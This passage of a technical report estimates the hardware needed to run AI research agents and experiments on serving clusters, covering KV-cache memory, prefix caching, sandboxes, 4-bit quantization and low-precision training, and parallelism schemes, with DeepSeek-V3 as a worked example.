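| 10,000 | 2,276 | 69,000 tokens/s | 310 |
| 50,000 | 455 | 14,000 tokens/s | 62 |
| 200,000 | 113 | 3,400 tokens/s | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 22 | 670 tokens/s | 3 |

These are upper limits, and with short contexts the arithmetic units or the links between chips would probably become the bottleneck first. Models with sparse attention, which read only part of the cache for each token, slow down less as contexts grow.

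Long contexts also slow down other requests in the same batch, because all requests in a batch advance together. Chang and colleagues found that a request with a 10,000-token context took 8.0 milliseconds per output token when run alone. This rose to 11.1 milliseconds when they added one request with a 128,000-token context, and to 14.4 when they added two. If a company runs research agents and customer chats on the same chips, its customers will notice slower responses.

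### Keeping caches between calls

Running agents would be impractical without prefix caching. The server keeps the KV cache from the previous call and processes only the tokens that come after it. If it had to process the whole context every time, the median call in *TraceLab* would involve processing about 137 times as many tokens.

The saved cache is valid only up to the first token that differs from the previous call. Agents therefore reuse more of it when they only add to the end of their history than when they rearrange it. Chang and colleagues found that Claude Code reused up to 99 per cent of its input, whereas an agent that kept restructuring its context sometimes reused 1 per cent or less. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports measured reuse rates between 84.6 and 99.5 per cent.

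In *TraceLab*, the rate was 95.7 per cent overall, 97.5 per cent when the agent was continuing after a tool call and 84.4 per cent after a message from a person. People take long enough to reply that the server often deletes the cache first. Research agents that work without supervision should be closer to 97.5 per cent, provided their tools are quick.

Training experiments are slow, and while an agent waits for one, its cache occupies memory that another agent could use. Zhu and colleagues estimated what it would cost to keep the caches of waiting sessions for different lengths of time.

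| Time before deletion | Input found in the cache | Memory for waiting sessions, relative to active ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 85.4% | 0.74 |
| 5 minutes | about 94% | about 1.9 |
| 1 hour | 98.6% | 5.07 |

If the eight chips kept every cache in HBM for an hour, only about 19 of their 113 contexts would belong to agents that were generating text at any moment. The share could be even lower for research agents. One machine-learning research agent that Chang and colleagues tested spent 90 per cent of its time running experiments. At that rate, nine agents would be waiting for every one that was generating.

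Operators usually move waiting caches to solid-state drives or to the host computer's memory, which is cheaper and larger than HBM. Quilici and colleagues cite a test in which reloading a 32,000-token prefix from host memory took 0.32 seconds, while recomputing it took about 2.5 seconds. Three terabytes of host memory would hold 213 of the 14 GB caches. Because host memory usually also holds copies of the contents of HBM, Quilici and colleagues suggest having 1.5 to 3 times as much host memory as HBM available for caches.

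Drives hold more than memory but are slower, and the links to them can become the bottleneck. *DualPath* (2026) addresses clusters that run prefill and decode on separate machines, where loading caches from storage can saturate the prefill machines' links while the decode machines' links have spare capacity. Using both sets of links raised throughput by up to 1.87 times for offline work, which includes most research agents.

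For very long experiments, the operator can delete the agent's cache and recompute it afterwards. At 2.5 seconds per 32,000 tokens, recomputing a 200,000-token context would take 16 seconds, or somewhat more because attention requires more computation per token as contexts grow. That delay matters little after an hour-long experiment but is long compared with a four-second command, so the caches worth keeping close to the chips are those of agents on short pauses.

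### What AgentX tests

Single-turn benchmarks send a prompt, collect the answer and throw everything away, so they can't detect problems with any of this. AgentX, described in SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*, instead replays 393 real Claude Code sessions, replacing the original content with synthetic text but keeping the same lengths, pauses and repeated prefixes. In 44 per cent of the sessions, the main agent starts subagents, which work on parts of the task in parallel with their own contexts. AgentX sends each call only after the calls it depends on have finished. It measures how well a system serves agents, not whether the agents do good work.

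Memory makes a large difference to the results. A server with eight Nvidia B300 GPUs ran 384 simultaneous sessions of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model. It kept about 43 million tokens of cache in HBM and found 91 per cent of its input there. A server with eight B200s, which have two-thirds as much HBM, could hold only about 22 million tokens. With 196 sessions, it found 73 per cent of its input in HBM and nearly 20 per cent in host memory. Since the weights take up the same space on both servers, 50 per cent more memory gave almost twice as much cache.

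The 384 sessions exceed the 113 agents estimated above, even though the B300 has the same 288 GB per chip and the model is more than twice as large. DeepSeek V4's more compressed cache accounts for much of the difference. SemiAnalysis also counts paused sessions, and many of the contexts are shorter than 200,000 tokens.

Many of the other problems AgentX exposed were in software. AMD's serving engine found only 5.6 per cent of its input in the cache until engineers corrected how it stored recent tokens, which raised the share to 96.45 per cent. On an Nvidia system, requests kept reaching GPUs that didn't hold their caches, so the system reused 28.8 per cent of its input when it could have reused 96 per cent. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* reports that AMD GPUs made poor use of host memory because their software lacked a function for copying many blocks of data at once.

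These results suggest that a cluster that serves chat well could at first run research agents poorly, and that engineers could fix most of the problem without changing the hardware. They are also a reason for caution about Jalapeño, because OpenAI's published results for the chip come from single-turn tests, and Shan and colleagues had seen no AgentX runs on it by late August 2026.

### Host processors, sandboxes and storage

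A chat server's host computer mostly prepares inputs and passes on outputs. An agent also needs somewhere to run its code, usually a sandbox. A sandbox is an isolated environment with its own files and programs, so mistakes there can't damage anything else.

Sandboxes account for much of the time agents take. In *TraceLab*, tools took about 60 per cent of the time between a user's request and the final answer. *AgentCgroup* (2026) attributes 40 to 45 per cent of task time to the model, 31 to 48 per cent to starting the sandbox and the agent, and the rest to running tools. Operators can avoid much of the start-up time by keeping sandboxes ready. With faster accelerators, the remaining sandbox time becomes a larger share of the total, as *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025) found in a comparison of two systems.

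*AgentLens* (2026) found that agents leave the processor idle for long stretches but use it heavily while a tool is running, which makes it hard to decide how many cores to provide. Chang and colleagues ran the same installation task in eight sandboxes at once. The task took 54 seconds on average when each sandbox had 16 processors to itself, and 66 seconds when all eight shared the same 128 processors. If all 113 agents from the earlier example needed 16 processors at the same moment, they would need 1,808 in total. That would rarely happen, since most tool calls finish within seconds, but a host computer chosen for chat could easily fall short during busy periods. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026) found that the time agents spend on the processor depends most on the speed of each core, especially when many agents run together,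 so adding cores is only part of the answer.

Memory needs are just as uneven. The median sandbox in the tests by Chang and colleagues peaked at about 0.8 GB, but one reached 28 GB while compiling and testing code. At the median, 113 agents would need about 90 GB, and if ten of them reached 28 GB at the same time, they would add about 270 GB. A host with terabytes of memory can handle this, but memory used by sandboxes is unavailable for caches. The operator also has to store each agent's files, because losing them would mean losing its work.

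None of this has to happen on the accelerators' hosts. Chang and colleagues found that an agent session moves tens of megabytes between its components, which any data-centre network can carry. A company can therefore put the sandboxes on ordinary servers elsewhere or rent servers from a cloud provider. A shortage of processors would delay a switch to research agents but would rarely prevent one.

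The sandboxes that matter most for AI research are an exception, because they contain accelerators for the experiments. Chang and colleagues estimate that sandboxes account for more than 99 per cent of the cost of running their machine-learning research agent, whereas *TasteVal* implies about a dollar of model calls for each dollar of experiments. The estimates differ partly because Chang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is much cheaper than the Opus model in *TasteVal*, and partly because the tasks were different. Depending on the model and the task, model calls might therefore take from 1 to 50 per cent of a research budget.

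### When the internal model is larger

A company may want its agents to use an internal model larger than the ones it serves, which would leave less memory for KV caches. On the eight chips in the example, doubling the weights to 1,342 GB would reduce the number of agents from 113 to about 66. Tripling them would leave room for 18, and a model four times as large wouldn't fit. Storing the weights in fewer bits would free memory for more agents.

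This already happens with open models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Quilici and colleagues report that it doesn't fit on a server with eight B200s. NVIDIA says its 72-GPU GB300 rack processes up to 15 times as much AgentX work per megawatt as an eight-GPU H200 server when running the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times as much when running Kimi K3. NVIDIA sells the rack, and these figures are for the most favourable cases. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* notes that nobody had yet written the tuned kernels the model needs on the H200's generation of chips, so some of the gap is due to missing software.

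Spreading the model over several servers solves the memory problem but adds network traffic. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token travels to the chips that hold its experts and back in every layer. Zhao and colleagues calculated the resulting speed limit for DeepSeek-V3, with one expert on each chip and 32 tokens per chip at a time. Over a 400-gigabit network, communication alone takes 14.76 milliseconds per output token, which limits each user to about 67 tokens a second. Over the links inside an Nvidia rack, which run at 900 gigabytes a second, the limit is about 1,200 tokens a second. Both figures are theoretical, but 67 tokens a second would be fast enough for most research agents. An older cluster with modest links could therefore run a model that is too large for any one of its servers.

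Changing models also lengthens the switching time, since each machine has to load the new weights. To measure the delay that careless loading can cause, Phung and Thain (2025) ran a batch of inference with a small model on spare GPUs that other jobs could reclaim at any time. When the software kept the weights and other setup on each machine for reuse, the job took 13.1 minutes, compared with 11.4 hours on a single dedicated GPU. Much of that gain presumably came from using many GPUs. But a version that handled the setup poorly, also on spare GPUs, took 1.6 days, so careless setup can cancel the benefit of having more hardware.

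### The scale of ten thousand agents

The largest research effort by agents with published figures is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem used about 130 billion output tokens, an average of about 410,000 tokens a second, or 41 a second for each agent.

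With 200,000-token contexts, this output would take at least 120 of the example's eight-chip servers, or 960 chips. Measured by 8-bit speed, those chips equal about 2,400 H100s. The real number was probably higher, because OpenAI used an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its flagship at the time. OpenAI hasn't published the internal model's size.

The cost gives a second estimate. OpenAI executives put it in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). At $2.50 per H100-hour, the rate in *TasteVal*, $2 million to $9 million would pay for 9,000 to 41,000 H100s for 88 hours. This may be too high, because the executives may have calculated the cost at customer prices. At the $30 per million output tokens that OpenAI charged for the earlier GPT-5.5, the output alone would cost $3.9 million.

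The Navier–Stokes effort would have needed between 0.3 and 5 per cent of the serving half of OpenAI's 2025 fleet. That half is equivalent to about 870,000 H100s, and at the same rate it could run between 200,000 and 3.6 million agents like those in the effort at once. The upper figure assumes chips with as much memory as the TPU 8i. Sixteen actual H100s would have room for only about 39 contexts of 200,000 tokens alongside the weights, so 870,000 H100s could run about 2.1 million agents.

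Agents that work on mathematics mostly need to think and run small programs. Agents that do AI research also need accelerators for experiments, and these would run out much sooner. If each agent kept one H100 busy with experiments, the serving half of the fleet could support at most 870,000 agents, even if their own thinking used no hardware.

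## Quantized deployments: what low-precision copies and chips allow

Serving clusters often store a model's weights in 8 or 4 bits, and the newest chips are fastest at those precisions. Only the chips are a lasting obstacle to research, because their speed in each number format depends on their circuits, which software updates can't change. The company that trained the model can replace the quantized weights with the originals, which it still has, and most training experiments use a different, much smaller model anyway.

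### Scaling and rounding

A 4-bit number can take at most 16 values. In the 4-bit format that Nvidia's GPUs use, these are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Most weights are far smaller than 0.5, so the software divides each group of weights by a shared scaling factor before rounding. It usually chooses the factor that turns the largest weight in the group into a 6:

**scaling factor = largest weight ÷ 6**

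**restored weight = scaling factor × (weight ÷ scaling factor, rounded to an allowed value)**

In a group of four weights whose largest is 0.12, the scaling factor is 0.02.

| Original weight | Divided by 0.02 | Rounded and stored | Restored weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.120 | 6.00 | 6 | 0.12 |
| −0.046 | −2.30 | −2 | −0.04 |
| 0.031 | 1.55 | 1.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.004 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

A single outlier makes the rounding worse for its whole group. If the first weight were 0.6, the scaling factor would be 0.1, and the third weight would come back as 0.05 instead of 0.03. This is why groups are small. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a format in which 16 numbers share one 8-bit scaling factor, so each weight takes about 4.5 bits to store. The older MXFP4 format uses groups of 32 and allows only powers of two as scaling factors, so its rounding errors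 are larger.

### Why small updates vanish

The third weight in the table is stored as 0.03, and the nearest values it could move to are 0.02 and 0.04. Suppose the optimizer raises it by 0.0001. The result, 0.0301, rounds back to 0.03, so the update is lost. After a thousand such steps, the weight is still 0.03.

The 32-bit master copy in the training state solves this. The optimizer adds its updates to that copy, and the software makes a new 4-bit version from it for each training step. After 51 updates, a master weight that began at 0.03 has reached 0.0351, so its 4-bit version moves to 0.04.

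Stochastic rounding is a remedy that needs fewer resources but is less accurate. It would round 0.0301 up to 0.04 with 1 per cent probability and down to 0.03 otherwise. The result is correct on average, but individual weights move in large random jumps.

*ECO* (Nikdan, Zandieh and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of rounding on models with 30 million to 800 million parameters, storing the weights in 8 bits without a master copy. With ordinary rounding, training diverged at all six sizes. With stochastic rounding, the largest model finished with a loss (its prediction error) of 2.95, compared with 2.53 for normal 16-bit training. The paper's own method reached 2.54 by adding each step's rounding error to the optimizer's momentum, so that later steps make up for it. In pretraining a mixture-of-experts model with 2.1 billion parameters, the method also reduced the memory for weights and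 optimizer values from 12 bytes per parameter to 9. Nine bytes is still 16 times what a serving copy needs at 4.5 bits per weight.

Researchers can also freeze the 4-bit weights and train an adapter, as in the widely used QLoRA method. An adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen one. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while an adapter for it with an inner dimension of 16 has 131,072, or 0.8 per cent as many. Only the adapter needs gradients and optimizer values, and it stays in higher precision so that rounding doesn't erase small updates.

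A 70-billion-parameter model takes about 39 GB at 4.5 bits per weight, and the training state for adapters of this size adds about 9 GB. Both fit on one H100, with about 32 GB left for activations. The full training state of the same model would take 1,120 GB, the memory of 14 H100s. Adapters suit fine-tuning experiments, but testing a new architecture or new pretraining data usually requires training all the weights.

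### How well 4-bit agents work

The low-precision copy matters more for research agents, because they use it to reason. An agent may make hundreds of model calls in one task, so errors too rare to matter in a chat could build up.

The best recent measurements show that models lose little accuracy at 4 bits. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares a 120-billion-parameter model in 16 bits with a version that stores most of its weights in 4. The score fell from 51.8 to 51.3 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, and rose from 60.7 to 62.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. The median benchmark score was 99.62 per cent of the original, and the 4-bit version delivered 2.43 times the throughput on an agent workload. However, on a test of finding the right item among similar ones in a 128,000-token context, three candidate 4-bit versions scored between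 2.65 and 3.63 points lower than the original, much more than random variation would likely explain. NVIDIA also gave the released version extra training to recover accuracy, so a conversion without that training might do worse.

Below 4 bits the losses can be severe, and short tests miss them. In *NariQ*, Kim (2026) studied versions of a 27-billion-parameter model on DeepSWE, whose tasks take about 150 tool calls and 50 minutes on average. One 3-bit version scored within a point of the original on a mathematics competition but solved only 63 per cent as many DeepSWE tasks. In the same published results, two versions near 4 bits solved 90 and 93 per cent as many as the original. Kim then made a 3-bit version, using recordings of the original model's agent sessions to decide where accuracy mattered most. It solved 47 of the 113 tasks, against 44 for the original. The method of quantization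 can therefore matter as much as the number of bits.

Final scores can also hide mistakes that an agent later corrects. Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, tested agents on customer-service tasks. Quantizing one model to 4 bits barely changed its score on telecom tasks (66.7 per cent before, 65.4 after), but the share of its tool calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5 to 38.3 per cent. The benchmark allows ten failed calls per task, which was usually enough for the agent to recover. Counting only successes with at most two failed calls widened the gap in scores to 16.7 points. Errors rose significantly in only two of the ten combinations of model and task domain tested. A research agent might lose a few seconds to a mistyped command, but it can waste hours of accelerator time by configuring an experiment wrongly.

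Other studies are harder to apply to research agents. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) found no significant loss in four coding models at 4 bits, but it allowed at most five tool calls per problem. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) reports that Dong and colleagues found drops of 1 to 3 per cent in tool use and workflow generation, but 10 to 15 per cent in real-world applications.

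If a 4-bit copy is too error-prone, the company can load a more precise one and run fewer agents. The eight-chip server in the earlier example would have room for about 134 agents at 4.5 bits per weight, 113 at 8 bits, and 66 at 16 bits.

### What a low-precision chip is fast at

Chips multiply numbers with fewer bits faster because the circuits are smaller and there is less data to move. The table gives the peak speeds of two current Nvidia GPUs, relative to each GPU's own 16-bit speed, from *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*. It also includes the one peak speed that Gupta and Mugazambi give for Google's serving chip.

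| Format | Nvidia GB200 | Nvidia GB300 | TPU 8i |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit | 1× | 1× | Not given |
| 8-bit | 2× | 2× | Not given |
| 4-bit | 4× | 6× | 10.1 petaFLOPS |

On the TPU 8t, Google's training chip, 4-bit arithmetic doubles the throughput of the matrix unit. If the same is true of the TPU 8i, its 8-bit peak is about 5 petaFLOPS.

The GB300's extra 4-bit speed does not speed up training in other formats. A GB300 cluster with the same 4-bit rating as a GB200 cluster has only two-thirds of its 8-bit and 16-bit speed. For such training, the GB300 cluster's conversion ratio measured against the GB200 cluster would be at most about 0.67. Rating fleets by 8-bit speed, as Epoch AI does, avoids this problem for these two chips, but it would not reveal an inference chip with unusually slow 16-bit arithmetic.

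### Training in 8 and 4 bits

A chip that is fast only at low precision is more useful for research if models can be trained at low precision. Researchers can now train in 8 bits with little difficulty. DeepSeek-V3 was the first large open model trained this way. Zhao and colleagues report that DeepSeek first tried the method on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters and lost less than 0.25 per cent in accuracy compared with 16-bit training.

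Evidence for 4-bit training is newer and comes mostly from NVIDIA. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* describes training a 12-billion-parameter model. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) describes training two mid-sized models with an improved recipe. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the largest run.

| Model trained in 4 bits | Training tokens | How much higher its loss was | Compared with |
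| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 billion parameters | 10 trillion | Under 1% for most of the run, just over 1.5% near the end | 8-bit training |
| Nemotron-H, 8 billion | 1 trillion | Under 1.2% | 16-bit training |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, 30 billion | 1 trillion | Under 0.81% | 16-bit training |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, 550 billion | 20 trillion | Under 0.4% on average | Short 16-bit continuations |

NVIDIA measured the 0.4 per cent gap by taking copies of Ultra at three points in the run and training each in 16 bits for another 74 billion tokens. The full gap may be larger, because NVIDIA didn't train a second Ultra in 16 bits from the start. Still, larger models seem to tolerate 4-bit training better. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) found a gap of just under 1 per cent for a model that uses 3 billion parameters per token and under 0.6 per cent for one that uses 8 billion.

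Nikdan and colleagues' 16-bit results give a rough estimate of how much extra compute it takes to close a gap in loss. Going from 430 million to 800 million parameters, with training data in proportion, took about 3.5 times the compute and lowered the loss by 4.4 per cent. At that rate, closing a gap of 1 per cent takes about 32 per cent more compute, and closing a gap of 0.4 per cent takes about 12 per cent more. Large models probably need a larger increase, because their loss falls more slowly as compute grows.

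Benchmarks suggest a smaller penalty. The 12-billion-parameter model scored 62.58 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62 for the 8-bit version, though it was about 3 points worse at coding. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that switching the Nemotron 3 Super model to 8 bits late in training improved its loss but not its task accuracy, so NVIDIA trained it in 4 bits throughout.

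#### What stays in higher precision

"4-bit training" means that most of the large matrix multiplications take 4-bit inputs. NVIDIA's recipe for the 12-billion-parameter model keeps the embeddings, attention calculations, normalization and output layer in 16 or 32 bits. The master weights, weight gradients and optimizer values stay in 32 bits, so 4-bit training does little to reduce the memory needed for the training state. About 15 per cent of the linear layers, mostly at the end of the network, also stay in higher precision. When NVIDIA put every linear layer in 4 bits, training diverged. Agrusa and colleagues saw the same divergence in their 8-billion-parameter model, after more than 300 billion tokens.

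Those few 16-bit layers take up a lot of time on a chip built for 4-bit speed. At peak rates, a GB300 does 16-bit arithmetic six times slower than 4-bit. If 85 per cent of the linear-layer arithmetic were in 4 bits and 15 per cent in 16, the 16-bit part would take about half the time. If 16-bit arithmetic were 16 times slower, that part would take about three-quarters.

Measured speed-ups are much smaller than the peak rates suggest. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports that 4-bit arithmetic made training of a 4-billion-parameter model about 20 per cent faster than 16-bit training. This would happen if only 22 per cent of the original time went on work that became four times faster. By the rough estimate above, a 20 per cent speed-up would more than offset a loss gap of 0.4 per cent, but would not offset one of 1 per cent.

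Low-precision training makes serving chips more usable for research, but most of the benefit so far comes from 8-bit training. The 4-bit results also depend on features that other chips may lack. NVIDIA's recipe needs stochastic rounding for gradients, which Blackwell GPUs do in hardware. OpenAI's Jalapeño uses MXFP formats, and NVIDIA found that models train consistently worse in MXFP4 than in NVFP4. Training also depends on how precisely a chip adds numbers. Zhao and colleagues complain that NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs keep only 13 fraction bits when they add up 8-bit products, which affects the stability of large training runs.

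### When a low-precision experiment misleads

Researchers run most training experiments to compare methods, and rounding can make the worse method look better even if both models train well. Suppose method B gives a loss 0.3 per cent lower than method A in 16-bit training. In 4-bit training, rounding raises A's loss by 0.8 per cent, but it raises B's by 1.2 per cent because B produces more outliers. B now looks about 0.1 per cent worse than A, and the researcher drops the better method. Repeating the experiment wouldn't help, because rounding would raise B's loss more than A's every time.

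Random noise is easier to deal with. Agrusa and colleagues trained models three times with the same 4-bit recipe and found that the final training loss of the 30-billion-parameter model varied by about 0.06 per cent. This implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.035 per cent for a single run, or 0.05 per cent for the difference between two. Distinguishing an improvement of 0.05 per cent from chance would take about four runs of each method. Agrusa and colleagues didn't repeat the 16-bit runs, so their figures don't show how much of this noise the 4-bit format causes.

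Short experiments can also rank 4-bit recipes incorrectly. When Agrusa and colleagues compared such recipes, the order didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and the weaker recipes often looked better at first. A researcher with a small borrowed cluster might stop long before reaching that point.

Shang (2026), in *Predicting Lost Updates Is Not Enough to Choose a Rounding Policy*, found an even clearer reversal. In short runs that continued training a 410-million-parameter model, about 99.7 per cent of the 8-bit weights stayed the same at each update, but ordinary rounding gave a lower loss than either stochastic rounding or 32-bit weights. In Shang's earlier experiments, which trained different models from scratch for 10,000 updates, 32-bit weights did best and ordinary rounding worst.

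Many useful experiments have effects too large for low precision to matter. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that adding synthetic question-and-answer data raised a model's score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9, a gain that rounding errors are unlikely to hide. The risk of a misleading result is greatest for small improvements to optimizers, normalization or learning rates, because these affect the size of the numbers that the chip has to round. A sensible compromise is to screen ideas in low precision and repeat the closest comparisons in 16 bits, which a serving chip can do if its 16-bit arithmetic is reasonably fast.

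The problem hardly arises if the company will also train and serve its main model in the experiment's format. DeepSeek served V3 in the same formats it had used for training. Zhao and colleagues describe 8-bit matrix multiplications, 8-bit numbers for sending tokens to the experts and 16-bit numbers for combining the results. A method that performs worse in a small experiment because of 8-bit rounding would probably do so in DeepSeek's full run as well, so the comparison should include that penalty. Using the same formats for training and serving also reduces the mismatch between rollouts and training in reinforcement learning. Since 8-bit training works on the GPUs that serve the model, DeepSeek's researchers can run experiments on them without changing the numerics.

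## Training experiments on small groups of linked chips

An experiment that fits on one chip doesn't need the network, but it may be slow. Training a billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens would take one H100 about three and a half days. Researchers who want results sooner, or whose model is too large for one chip's memory, have to split the work among several chips, which exchange data throughout the run.

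Serving clusters have fast links inside each scale-up domain. The network between domains may be weaker than in a cluster built for training, since separate copies of a served model can answer requests without exchanging data. How much a weaker network matters depends on how engineers divide the training run.

### Four ways to divide a run

In data parallelism, every chip holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch (the tokens the model sees before each weight update). At the end of the step, the chips average their gradients so that all the copies stay identical. They often do this in a ring. Each chip cuts its gradients into as many pieces as there are chips and passes one piece at a time to its neighbour, which adds its own values and passes on the sum. After one trip round the ring, each chip holds one finished piece, and a second trip delivers the finished pieces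 to all the others. For N chips:

**data each chip sends per step = 2 × (N − 1) ÷ N × size of the gradients**

A 7-billion-parameter model has 14 GB of gradients at 2 bytes each. To exchange them, each chip in a group of 72 sends 27.6 GB, and the amount approaches 28 GB in larger groups. Over a 400-gigabit network link, which carries 50 GB a second, the exchange takes about 0.56 seconds.

With a batch of 4 million tokens, each of the 72 chips has about 5.8 seconds of arithmetic per step, assuming each performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. Exchanging gradients would add at most 10 per cent to that time, and software can hide much of the delay by sending some gradients while the chip is still computing others. But if 1,152 chips shared the same batch, each would have only 0.36 seconds of arithmetic and would still have to send 28 GB.

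Averaging gradients in two stages reduces the traffic between servers. Suppose the 72 chips sit in nine servers of eight. The chips in each server first add up their gradients over the fast internal links, leaving each chip with an eighth of the server's summed gradients. Each chip then exchanges only that eighth with the other servers, sending about 3 GB across the network instead of 28 GB. Even at 5 GB a second, a tenth of the speed assumed above, this takes about 0.6 seconds. A serving cluster with a poor network between its servers could therefore train a 7-billion-parameter model at more than 90 per cent of full speed. The model's training state takes up 112 GB, too much for one H100, but the eight chips in a server can split it among themselves and keep the extra traffic on the internal links.

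Tensor parallelism splits the matrix multiplications inside each layer, so every chip computes part of a result and the chips must combine the parts before continuing. The usual arrangement needs two exchanges per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. A typical 7-billion-parameter model has 32 layers and represents each token as 4,096 numbers. If eight chips share it, each chip sends about 1.8 MB per token, spread over 128 exchanges. At 50 GB/s, the exchanges take 37 microseconds per token, while the arithmetic takes 13. Over the 900 GB/s links inside an Nvidia rack, the exchanges take 2 microseconds. The chips can do little else while they wait for each exchange, so engineers keep tensor parallelism inside a scale-up domain.

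Pipeline parallelism gives each chip or group of chips a few consecutive layers. A chip sends the next stage only the 4,096 numbers for each token, and gradients of the same size come back. In the eight-chip example, the traffic takes about 0.3 microseconds per token at 50 GB a second. The drawback is that later stages sit idle until the first results reach them. Engineers reduce this idle time by splitting the batch into micro-batches that pass through the stages one after another. With eight stages and 32 micro-batches, a simple schedule leaves each chip idle for 18 per cent of the time.

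Expert parallelism places a mixture-of-experts model's experts on different chips. Each token travels to its experts and back in every expert layer, as in serving, and training adds a second round trip in the backward pass.

| Method | What chips send | How often | Network time at 50 GB/s, compared with arithmetic | Where it can run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Gradients | Once per step | 10% | Across the scale-out network |
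| Pipeline | Activations between stages, gradients back | Twice per micro-batch at each boundary | 2.5% | Across the scale-out network |
| Tensor | Parts of each layer's results | Four times per layer | 280% | Inside a scale-up domain |
| Expert | Tokens and experts' results | Four times per expert layer | About 100% in DeepSeek-V3 | Best inside, possible across with much engineering |

### What a server, a rack or a pod can train

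A standard estimate of the arithmetic in a training run is:

**training operations = 6 × parameters × tokens**

The 6 is the sum of 2 for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass. For a mixture-of-experts model, the parameter count includes only those used for each token. The three models in the table get 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for making good use of a fixed amount of compute.

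| Run | Operations | Chips | Time | Chip-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 8 | 10 hours | 83 |
| 7 billion parameters, 140 billion tokens | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 72 | 2.4 days | 4,100 |
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1,152 | 15 days | 408,000 |
| A very large run | 10²⁶ | 1,152 | 7 years | 69 million |
| A very large run | 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 1 month | 69 million |

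A typical server has eight chips, an Nvidia rack has 72, and 16 such racks have 1,152. The times assume that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, with no loss to the network or to failures. They leave out the attention arithmetic that grows with context length.

The assumed speed is about 40 per cent of an H100's 16-bit peak, or 20 per cent of its 8-bit peak, and many experiments would run more slowly. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that pre-training reaches 15 to 35 per cent of the 16-bit peak on H800s, the export version of the H100. At those rates, the 7-billion-parameter run would take 2.7 to 6.4 days on 72 chips. Newer chips would be faster. If TPU 8i chips reached 20 per cent of their probable 8-bit peak, 72 of them would finish the run in about 23 hours. At the same rate, a full pod with 1,024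 active chips would still need about three years for 10²⁶ operations.

At the table's speed, about 8,700 H100s, or 1 per cent of the half of OpenAI's 2025 fleet used for serving, could complete roughly 50 of the 7-billion-parameter runs a day, or 2,500 of the smallest ones. Training a flagship model would occupy a large part of the fleet and need links across it.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the size of flagship runs

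In 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading open model on a cluster less than twice the size of those 16 racks. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes pre-training the 671-billion-parameter model on 14.8 trillion tokens in less than two months with 2,048 H800s. The model uses 37 billion parameters per token, so pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. All the stages of training together took 2.788 million GPU-hours, worth $5.6 million at $2 an hour, excluding DeepSeek's earlier research and test runs.

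By these figures, each GPU performed about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, close to the speed assumed in the table. At the same efficiency, 1,152 H800s would have finished pre-training in about 96 days.

Nvidia had cut the speed of the links inside the servers from 900 to 400 GB a second, counting both directions, to comply with export rules. In practice, each GPU could send about 160 GB a second. At that speed, GPUs using tensor parallelism in the 7-billion-parameter example would spend almost as much time exchanging data as doing arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues say DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training for this reason, though it can still be useful in serving, where it shortens the wait for each token.

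DeepSeek instead divided the layers into 16 pipeline stages of 128 GPUs each, spread the experts over groups of 64 GPUs in eight servers, and used data parallelism with the optimizer values split across chips. The experts were the difficult part because tokens had to cross the slower network between servers in layer after layer. DeepSeek therefore restricted each token to experts on at most four of the eight servers. A token crossed the network only once for each server it visited, and links inside the server then passed it to the right GPUs. The four-server limit therefore halved the worst-case network traffic.

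The remaining traffic still took about as long as the arithmetic, so DeepSeek ran the two at the same time. Its DualPipe schedule feeds micro-batches into the pipeline from both ends and pairs the forward pass of one with the backward pass of another. While a GPU computes for one micro-batch, it sends data for the other. This required storing a second copy of the model's parameters and using up to 20 of each GPU's processor blocks for communication instead of arithmetic.

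DeepSeek's cluster was small for a leading model, but each GPU had its own 400-gigabit link to the other servers. A serving cluster with the same number of GPUs and a tenth of that bandwidth could not have hidden DeepSeek-V3's expert traffic behind computation in the same way. It would have needed larger scale-up domains or a different model.

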